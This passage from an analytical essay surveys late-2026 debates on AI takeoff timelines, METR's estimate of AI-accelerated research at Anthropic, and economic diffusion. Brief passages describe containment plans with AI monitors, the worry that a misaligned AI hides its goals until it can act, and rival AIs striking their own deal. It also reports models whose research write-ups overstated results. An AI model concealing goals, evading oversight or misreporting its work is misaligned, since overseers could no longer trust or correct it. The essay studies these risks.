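2. Progress speeds up, because a company can run huge numbers of automated researchers and each improvement makes them better at finding the next. People who think AI research is short of computing power or real-world data, and not of researchers, get off here.
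3. AI surpasses people in every field, including the removal of bottlenecks. It might design quicker drug trials, build robot factories or persuade officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor get off here, because they think many of the limits lie outside the AI. Jones and Tonetti's model allows this step but can put it decades away.
4. From then on, the result depends on whether people control the AI. A small flaw in its goals can become a disaster once it has designed its own successors, while an AI that does what people want could give them almost anything. Kulveit and colleagues get off here, because they think people could lose their influence even to obedient AI. So does Cowen, who expects rival AI systems to check one another.

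This view does not require a sudden jump. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that automation of AI research would increase gradually, without a single moment when self-improvement begins. Scott Alexander and colleagues agreed in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, writing that "there are no discontinuities in our model". But they argued that a continuous curve can still be dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

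The two camps also agree, in a joint essay by Kapoor and colleagues, that AI will be a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the real world at the real world's pace. If they are wrong, a realistic novel about an office in 2026 could be accurate throughout and still end just before strong AGI arrives.

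### The forecast of November 2026

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would "likely arrive at some point in 2027", assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

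Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone on the team, had put the chance of the automated researcher arriving before 2029 at 50 percent. The main reason for the change was METR's estimate of how much AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the team's model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance.

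Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and the team's model gave February 2027 after they adjusted it to match METR's estimate. Several of these methods rely on figures from or about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

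The group's dates have moved a lot. According to Kapoor and colleagues, in the seven months after *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI moved from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, and their co-author Thomas Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. By April 2026 the trend had reversed. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group clearly responds to evidence, but any one of its dates deserves little weight.

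The four steps don't depend on automated researchers arriving in 2027. If they arrived in 2037, there would be ten more years of ordinary life to write about, but the ending could be the same.

### Replies to the normal-technology essay

Alexander and colleagues think Narayanan and Kapoor judged the speed of adoption by the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying sepsis software, when the boldest users will determine it. They cite a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Much of this adoption happened without any institution deciding on it.

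Those figures count people who have used a chatbot, so they don't show that hospitals or law firms have changed how they work. Alexander and colleagues make the stronger point that the AI Futures Project's scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and are very good at using their own models, so AI research could speed up even while organisations such as the tax office adopt AI slowly.

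They also doubt that driverless cars show a natural limit on the speed of learning. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so AI that learned as efficiently as a person wouldn't need two decades. One reader objected that people may learn such skills quickly because evolution has already given them much of what they need, which engineers can't simply copy. This objection weakens the comparison with teenagers as evidence for fast progress, though it doesn't show that machines can't learn as efficiently by other means.

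A later reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. But it argues that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and can't show what kind of technology they are adopting, so a slow transformation could still be unlike any before it.

The same reply cites the history of chess as a reason to doubt that people working with AI will stay ahead of AI alone. After the world champion Garry Kasparov lost to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted "centaur" teams of a person and a computer. These teams beat the strongest computers for years, but by about 2013 the person added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as an exception, so the reply gives protein structure prediction as a second case. Human methods had levelled off at about 40 percent accuracy, and the AI system AlphaFold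 reached about 90 percent.

It also cites a projection that AI will match superforecasters by mid-2027. Matching them wouldn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting, but a clear and lasting lead over trained teams would.

### A century of progress in a decade

In the optimistic version of the argument, AI also transforms research. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the research effort AI could supply grows about 25-fold a year. Suppose AI does 1 percent as much research as people this year, so that a writer could accurately call it a minor helper. At those rates, it would do about a quarter as much as people next year and nearly six times as much the year after.

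More research effort doesn't produce proportionally more discoveries, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. But they think AI could still produce a century of technological progress in a decade. They expect this even without recursive self-improvement, as long as AI can meaningfully replace human researchers. Someone could reject the AI Futures Project's account of runaway AI research and still expect very fast progress over a decade.

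Amodei predicts a similar compression for biology, with 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

MacAskill and Moorhouse show what such a decade might be like by imagining the history of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People would still think at their usual speed, so muddling through would become much harder even if AI did exactly what it was told.

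However, MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the "all or nothing" view, in which everything depends on whether AI is aligned. They list many other challenges, including new weapons, seizures of power by people and the rights of digital minds. If there were ten such challenges, each with an independent 70 percent chance of going well, all ten would do so only about 3 percent of the time, and nearly every other result would be mixed. Extreme outcomes would dominate only if one challenge overrode the rest. Extinction would do that and a permanent dictatorship might, but unfair ownership of asteroids probably wouldn't.

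### Could a mixed state last?

A mixed state can last indefinitely only if the chance of leaving it falls over time. If that chance stays at 5 percent a year, the state has a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years and an 8 percent chance of lasting fifty. If it starts at 5 percent and shrinks by a tenth each year, the state has about a 60 percent chance of lasting forever. People who think no middle outcome can last expect the yearly chance of leaving it to stay level or rise as AI improves, while supporters of muddling through expect it to fall as institutions learn.

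The AI Futures Project itself makes a good argument that partial control could work for a while. In *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, countries keep AIs as capable as the best human experts in guarded data centres. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that the data centres' outside connections would be so slow that a model would need decades to copy itself out. AIs from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour. Alexander thinks these measures could contain AIs at that level, but not a superintelligence.

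The best reply is that control can fail without anyone noticing. In the interview introduced by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo says that an AI with the wrong goals might realise this and hide it until it no longer needed to. Decades without an incident would then be weak evidence of safety. Partial control looks fairly durable only if people stop making AI more capable.

Several competing powers might also preserve a middle outcome by stopping one another from taking over. Very fast growth would make that balance hard to keep. Alexander gives the example of an American economy growing 150 percent a year while China's grows 100 percent. If they started out equal, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years. At growth rates of 3 and 2 percent, it would be only 10 percent larger. But nuclear weapons allow a small country to deter a much bigger one, so even a ninefold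 advantage might not be enough to take over. That protection would last until AI found a way to disable the weapons, or until the two sides' AIs made their own deal, as they do in *AI 2027*.

Power could also be divided within a country. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* expects that if alignment succeeds, power will by default go to a few dozen technology oligarchs and American officials, who would be too divided to be "crushingly dictatorial". Alexander calls this "technofeudalism". Since people who expect explosive change also predict this mixed outcome, their argument is much stronger against a gradual future than against a mixed one.

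Deliberate slowing is the most direct way to keep AI in the middle. Plan A would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Astral Codex Ten gives three reasons why the deal couldn't safely last much longer than a decade or two:

- Agreements break down. The Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years, and the main American and Russian nuclear treaties lasted a few decades.
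- A country might hide about 1.5 percent of its chips and use them to build dangerous AI, which would take somewhat more than a decade.
- Better methods and chips would eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment too small for inspectors to find.

The estimate for hidden chips assumes that the deal also slows the search for better methods. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, after just under four years, the hidden 1.5 percent could do what the country's full stock of chips could do when the deal began.

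Others think a pause could last longer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing superintelligence until people can build it safely, potentially for decades. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A suggested that tight limits on the chip supply alone might gain 15 to 30 years. Another commenter feared that researchers would publish a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would defeat any plan based on counting chips.

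Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI stayed at its mid-2026 level, it would change society over the next 20 years about as much as the internet has. A successful freeze would therefore produce something close to the future Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but only because governments had enforced the freeze. Such a future could last a generation, which is long enough to contain the events of most novels.

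Physical limits are the remaining possibility. Slow experiments and scarce materials would delay the extreme outcomes but not prevent them. A middle outcome would last only if there were a limit on how useful greater intelligence can be. Alexander and colleagues see no reason for that limit to be at the human level, and compare placing it there to assuming that the fastest runner has reached the speed of light. But a reader pointed out that athletes and ships have improved by smaller and smaller amounts. Alexander and colleagues also admit that the limits of forecasting are so poorly understood that people could already have reached them.

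### How holders of this view read the forecasts

Experts and superforecasters put most of their probability on intermediate outcomes, which looks like a serious problem for this view. Its holders answer with a distinction from an essay Cowen wrote in March 2020 about the new coronavirus. Cowen contrasted "growthers", who projected the growth in infections forward and expected a pandemic, with "base-raters", who noted that most of the world doesn't change very quickly most of the time. Alexander and colleagues think people who dismiss extreme AI outcomes as speculative are repeating the base-raters' mistake.

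Base-raters are often right, though, and Cowen noted that research on superforecasters supports their approach. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that one could answer with scares that came to nothing, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. The pandemic shows that an approach with a good record in ordinary times can fail at a turning point, but it doesn't show that AI is at one.

People who hold this view can also read many intermediate forecasts as describing an early stage, since the question about AI's effect on society went only as far as 2040. The experts answered in the spring of 2026, before the evidence that surprised Lifland and colleagues appeared.

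The forecasts of the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey are harder to explain this way, because they expected fairly ordinary growth in the late 2040s even if AI progress was rapid. Someone who expects an explosion has to say that these economists were picturing better tools instead of workers that can copy themselves. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't answer their specific reasons for expecting slow growth.

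This view needs a deadline to be testable, because without one its supporters could say after any number of quiet years that the break is still coming. The November forecast provides a deadline. If the leading AI companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2028, and nobody has deliberately slowed them down, even the slowest of the team's extrapolations will have been wrong.

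## Whether AI capability is levelling off or speeding up

People who expect a plateau and people who expect a takeoff disagree first about capability. By December 2026 there was little sign of a plateau. AI was improving faster than before on tasks whose results are easy to check, and AI itself was probably causing much of the speed-up. The evidence is more mixed for open-ended research, which requires deciding what is worth studying and noticing when an approach has failed.

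### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The staff would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

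The main public measure is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. That score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores indicated, in which case part of the speed-up is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

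METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues took to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. That possibility had been a good reason for doubt in the spring, when the writer Benjamin Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's impressive Mythos model was a single data point and might have needed an unusually large jump in compute.

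Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. That reading does not hold once scores from unreleased models are included.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

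AI capability grows because companies use more computing power and find methods that use it better. Suppose each contributes half of the usual growth. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, methods must improve three times as fast for capability to grow twice as fast, since (1 + 3)/2 = 2.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) adds that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments and researchers' work matter equally, finding better methods three times as fast with the same computing power takes nine times (3²) as much work. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times as much work, rising to perhaps ten because good ideas get harder to find.

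Anthropic staff informally report a 12-fold speed-up, but other estimates are far lower. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants typically thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. A trial with software developers found that AI made them only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR (2026) considered that result too low because the trial lacked many of the tasks and people that benefit most from AI.

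Cotra's calculation, run backwards, implies that researchers who did twice as much work would improve their methods about 1.4 times as fast, and that capability as a whole would grow only about 1.2 times as fast. So either Anthropic's staff get much more out of AI than the people in these studies did, or AI explains less of the doubling than METR thinks. The first is plausible, because Anthropic's staff have newer models and far more computing power to run them on.

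### Proofs, experiments and better methods

In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI agents' computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem about fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems in mathematics by October. In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a problem of that kind was about 2054. In October AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a basic assumption about how hard some logic problems are, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

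AI has also become better at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this with eight new AI research problems. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours. The researchers recruited 24 human experts to do the same job with the same coding AI, and compared each model with the best expert attempt on each problem.

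The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the experts, although the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, so they are quickly getting faster at reaching expert-level results. But their final scores, regardless of computing time, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results, which much research doesn't have.

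Better methods seem to matter more than many outsiders thought. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and public estimates of the computing power used had typically been too high. This weakens the argument that progress will stall once companies can't build much larger data centres, but Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

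### Where AI researchers still fail

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate computing power for experiments, and web access. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

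The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with research directions much like the authors' own, but ruled these out using small or artificial datasets and abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers criticised their drafts dozens of times and never recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

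Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, who worked on the study, are also well known for doubting explosive progress, though they recruited some collaborators who don't share their views.

Epoch AI found a similar weakness in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. They already had information about the human method, so their improvement is weak evidence that they are more inventive.

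*IdeaTaste* (2026) covers a much larger sample. AI agents read research published up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers people published in the same fields in 2026. The agents fell well short and had more trouble working out concrete approaches than finding the directions people later pursued. That fits what went wrong in the NeurIPS projects, although a proposal can be good without resembling anything people published.

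None of these failures contradicts METR's estimate. Anthropic's researchers can still choose the questions and throw out bad results, so AI could double the company's pace without being able to write a good paper alone. The dispute is over how far such help can go. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that AI will speed up narrow, checkable work, such as making models more efficient, but that this won't lead to explosive progress. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

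### How the forecasts have fared

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the actual pace of various measures with the pace predicted in *AI 2027*. In February 2026 it put progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and a preliminary update in July raised that to about 75 percent. At 75 percent, developments that take a year in the story take 16 months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70 to 90 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but most of these measures are public.

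Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR's estimate is right, AI was speeding up AI progress in November by as much as it does five months later in the scenario.

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the past 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months. The table combines examples from Todd with a software test from Lifland and Kokotajlo. Todd's own forecasts in the first two rows were higher than most people's.

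| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
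| SWE-bench Verified, a software test | Survey respondents: 88% by the end of 2025 | 81% |
| Economic output and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

This record is a good reason to expect capabilities earlier than the forecasting panels do, including the LEAP experts, whose median date for AGI was 2050. It is a weaker reason to trust the earliest dates, because the errors are closely related. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A forecaster who missed that one change, or expected it to fade, would have underestimated progress on many questions at once.

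The same forecasters were right about the economy. Organisations can be slow to use what AI can do, so forecasters can underestimate AI's test scores without underestimating its effect on society. If capability beat the forecasts while the economy did not, they may even have overestimated how quickly capability affects the economy. That would support Narayanan and Kapoor, but only slightly, because people such as Todd who took early AGI seriously also expected the economy of 2026 to look ordinary. But AI companies' revenue, which depends on people using AI, grew faster than expected.

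### What would settle more of the argument by the end of 2028

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models how AI could keep speeding up its own development without extra chips or human researchers. AI would have to both take over more research tasks and do more work per chip on the tasks it already performs. If it only takes over more tasks, the same chips have to cover more work, and if it only becomes more efficient, the people doing the remaining tasks limit the pace of progress.

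Tadepalli expresses progress in taking over tasks and in efficiency as returns, roughly the number of times each doubles when total research effort doubles. Both returns must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating. The best estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, but both are very uncertain. Runaway progress occurred in 49 percent of the simulations overall, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains, and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, so it could miss a bottleneck there.

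Better measurements of efficiency would therefore help a lot. The table lists other results that should change a fair reader's mind, though the thresholds are judgement calls.

| Evidence by the end of 2028 | Towards a plateau | Towards a takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| METR-style assessments at several companies | Progress at half the pre-October 2025 rate or less | Progress at three times that rate or more, mostly because of AI |
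| AI attempts at 20 or more unpublished research questions | New models do no better than those of 2026 | The original authors would accept half of the papers |
| Inventing training methods the models have never seen | Still less than a quarter of the human gain | Usually as good as the human method |
| Final scores on *TasteVal* | Take more than two years to double | Double within six months |
| Computing power needed for a fixed level of performance | Falls much more slowly, despite more research | Falls faster, even without more chips or researchers |

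If AI progress returned to its pace of 2024 and early 2025, AI would still be improving quickly, as the tax-office scenario assumes. That would weaken the case for a takeoff, but it would not be a plateau. Evidence of a plateau would also have to come from a period when companies were not deliberately slowing down, and from tests that are hard enough. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few tasks long enough to measure the model properly, and scores on a test like that can flatten while the models keep improving.

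Results from open-ended research would be more informative than further solved theorems. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

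## How fast capability turns into economic and social change

By the spring of 2026 nearly half of American workers used AI for their jobs, but only about one work hour in sixteen involved AI, and national productivity showed no clear effect. People can make AI's spread look very fast or very slow depending on which of these figures they quote.

Access means that a person or firm has AI available or has tried it. Regular use means relying on it every week. Work is reorganised when a firm changes who does what because of AI, and measured output is the result that finally appears in economic statistics. People who expect rapid change often cite access, as Alexander and colleagues did when they pointed out that 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT. Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on how long people use AI and whether firms have reorganised work around it, while Acemoglu's estimate concerns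 output.

### Counting firms and workers

The most frequent measurements of AI use by businesses are American. The US Census Bureau sends its business survey to 200,000 firms every two weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Ramp, which provides payment cards to companies, looks instead at what its customers buy, and the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports its results. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

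The main source of data on workers is the Real-Time Population Survey, which questions about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 online each quarter. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) weight the answers to match the official labour force survey, and their results agree well with government figures on hours and earnings. The polling company Gallup also surveys employees.

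| Measurement | What counts as using AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, early October 2026 | The firm used it in the past two weeks | 24.6% of firms |
| Ramp, September 2026 | The firm paid for an AI product | Over 50% of firms |
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | An executive reports active use | 69% of firms |
| Real-Time Population Survey, May 2026 | The worker uses generative AI for the job | 45% of workers |
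| Gallup, third quarter of 2025 | The employee uses it a few times a year or more | 45% of employees |
| Gallup, same survey | The employee uses it daily | About 10% of employees |

All the measures with a trend are rising. The Census figure was 17.3 percent in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that 33 percent of workers used AI for their jobs in August 2024. It also found that 62 percent of working-age adults, well over 100 million people, now use AI somewhere in their lives.

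The surveys disagree partly because the Census Bureau's headline figure counts every firm equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but those firms employed 32 percent of workers. By October, 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used it.

The wording of the question matters about as much. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms about AI used "in producing goods or services", and about 10 percent said yes. It then asked about use in "any of its business functions", and the figure rose to about 18 percent. A plumber who writes adverts with a chatbot might answer no to the first question and yes to the second. In October 2026 the Bureau changed the question again to comply with an executive order that renames AI "Super Intelligence", so the next figures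 may not be comparable either.

The other measures have their own biases. Ramp's customers aren't a random sample of American firms, and its figures miss free tools and AI built into other software. Executives may not know what their staff do with a chatbot.

Chat logs from AI companies are an imperfect way around these problems because they show only what people type. More than 15 percent of the ChatGPT conversations in one dataset fall under "edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations that officially include that task. Without data on users' jobs, a program would classify both a lawyer revising a contract and a scientist revising a paper as editors. Bick and colleagues therefore think the logs are a poor guide to which occupations use AI most.

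### The forecast for 2030

Hours measure AI use better than the number of users does, because someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user. The Real-Time Population Survey asks people on how many workdays they used AI last week and roughly how long they spent actively using it. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, Bick, Blandin and Deming take the midpoint of the range these answers allow. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of all work hours assisted by AI rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 6.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

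The median expert on the LEAP panel predicted that AI would assist 4 percent of US work hours in 2025, 8 percent in 2027 and 18 percent in 2030, according to the prediction-market page *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the public expected only 10 percent in 2030. The experts' 2025 forecast was probably a little low, since the survey found 5.2 percent in early 2026.

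| | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| The share keeps gaining 1.5 points a year | 7.8% | 12% |
| The share keeps growing by a third each year | 8.4% | 20% |
| LEAP's median expert | 8% | 18% |

So far the experts look about right. Next year's figures won't show which projection is better, because the two barely differ until 2028 or so. The estimate of growth of a third a year is also based on only a few quarterly surveys, and the share rose by a full percentage point between the last two.

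Assisted hours could become misleading as AI agents improve. If a programmer spends ten minutes giving instructions to an agent that then works all night, only those ten minutes count as assisted. If AI takes over a task completely, no worker is left to report using AI for it.

### How deeply AI has changed work

In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 percent of employed adults had used AI for work in the previous week. If they worked average hours, they spent about 16 percent of their work time using it. They reported saving time equal to 2.2 percent of all workers' hours, or about 21 minutes for each hour of use.

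People aren't always good at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In 2025 METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 real tasks done by 16 experienced programmers on software they knew well. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, and one small trial isn't enough to correct a national survey, but it is a good reason to distrust small self-reported gains.

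There is little sign that firms have reorganised around AI. The St. Louis Fed calls adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3 percent of job tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who do them. Even for preparing research reports, only 61 percent use it. If firms had redesigned these tasks around AI, nearly everyone doing them would presumably use it. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, executives, who may be in charge of such redesigns, used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten reported that it had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years.

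The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years. Firms have become fairly good at predicting their own adoption. According to the technology news site TechInformed, a government paper compared firms' plans with their behaviour and found that in late 2025 just over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were. But it is much easier for a firm to predict whether it will adopt AI than how AI will affect its business.

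### Jobs, pay and national output

The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.3 percent reported an increase, 2.0 percent a decrease and 95.7 percent no change (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

That rules out large job losses at existing firms, as far as their managers can tell, but it could easily miss a drop in openings for beginners. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records to show that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Other explanations are possible, including high interest rates and a cutback in hiring after the technology industry's pandemic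 spree, though the decline remained when the researchers compared workers within the same firms. LEAP's experts expected white-collar employment to grow by 2 percent by 2030, well below the 6.8 percent that past trends would give.

American productivity, or output per hour worked, grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures fluctuate. Growth over the whole year was 2.1 percent (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), the same as the yearly average since 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). Productivity has grown 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, up from 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019, but the more recent period began three years before ChatGPT was released.

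Even an effect as large as workers report would be hard to find in these statistics. The share of hours saved rose from 1.6 to 2.2 percent in about a year and a half. If people turned every saved minute into extra output, that would add only 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which often changes by more than that for other reasons. The lack of a visible effect therefore isn't strong evidence for slow diffusion, and optimists can't claim the 3.6 percent as support for their view either.

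Pay has risen more slowly than productivity. Real hourly compensation grew 1.0 percent over the year, and workers' share of business output fell to 53.0 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947. Kulveit and colleagues list a falling labour share among their warning signs. But the share was declining long before generative AI, so the latest fall is weak evidence of their scenario.

AI is easier to see in investment. TechInformed reports that five large American technology companies spent $412 billion on capital investment in 2025, about 1.3 percent of US output. Much of that money goes on data centres. Building them adds to measured output, after subtracting the value of imported chips, whether or not anyone later finds the AI useful.

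Projections of AI's economic effect differ widely. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that the American economy will be 1.5 percent larger in 2035 than it would be without AI. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, estimates that better models could raise productivity by about 20 percent over a decade.

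### What happened with electricity

Narayanan uses the electrification of factories as a model for AI, and it is also economic historians' usual example of slow gains from a new technology. Thomas Edison opened the Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1920 and nearly four-fifths by 1929.

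Warren Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) explains why replacing the steam engine with one large electric motor saved some fuel and little else. The motor still turned a long iron shaft that drove every machine, so the whole system ran even if only one machine was in use. Owners had built factories several storeys high to keep the shafts short, and put the machines that needed the most power closest to the engine.

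Once each machine had its own motor, firms could rearrange the floor, build cheap single-storey factories with good light, and repair one machine without stopping the rest. Paul David, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), gives several reasons why the change took so long. Old factories still made money, so replacing them early was wasteful. Power was expensive until large stations supplied whole regions, and architects and engineers had to learn how to design the new plants. Productivity growth in American manufacturing then rose from well under 1 percent a year in the 1910s to about 5 percent in the 1920s. David found that the spread of electric motors could statistically account for roughly half of that increase.

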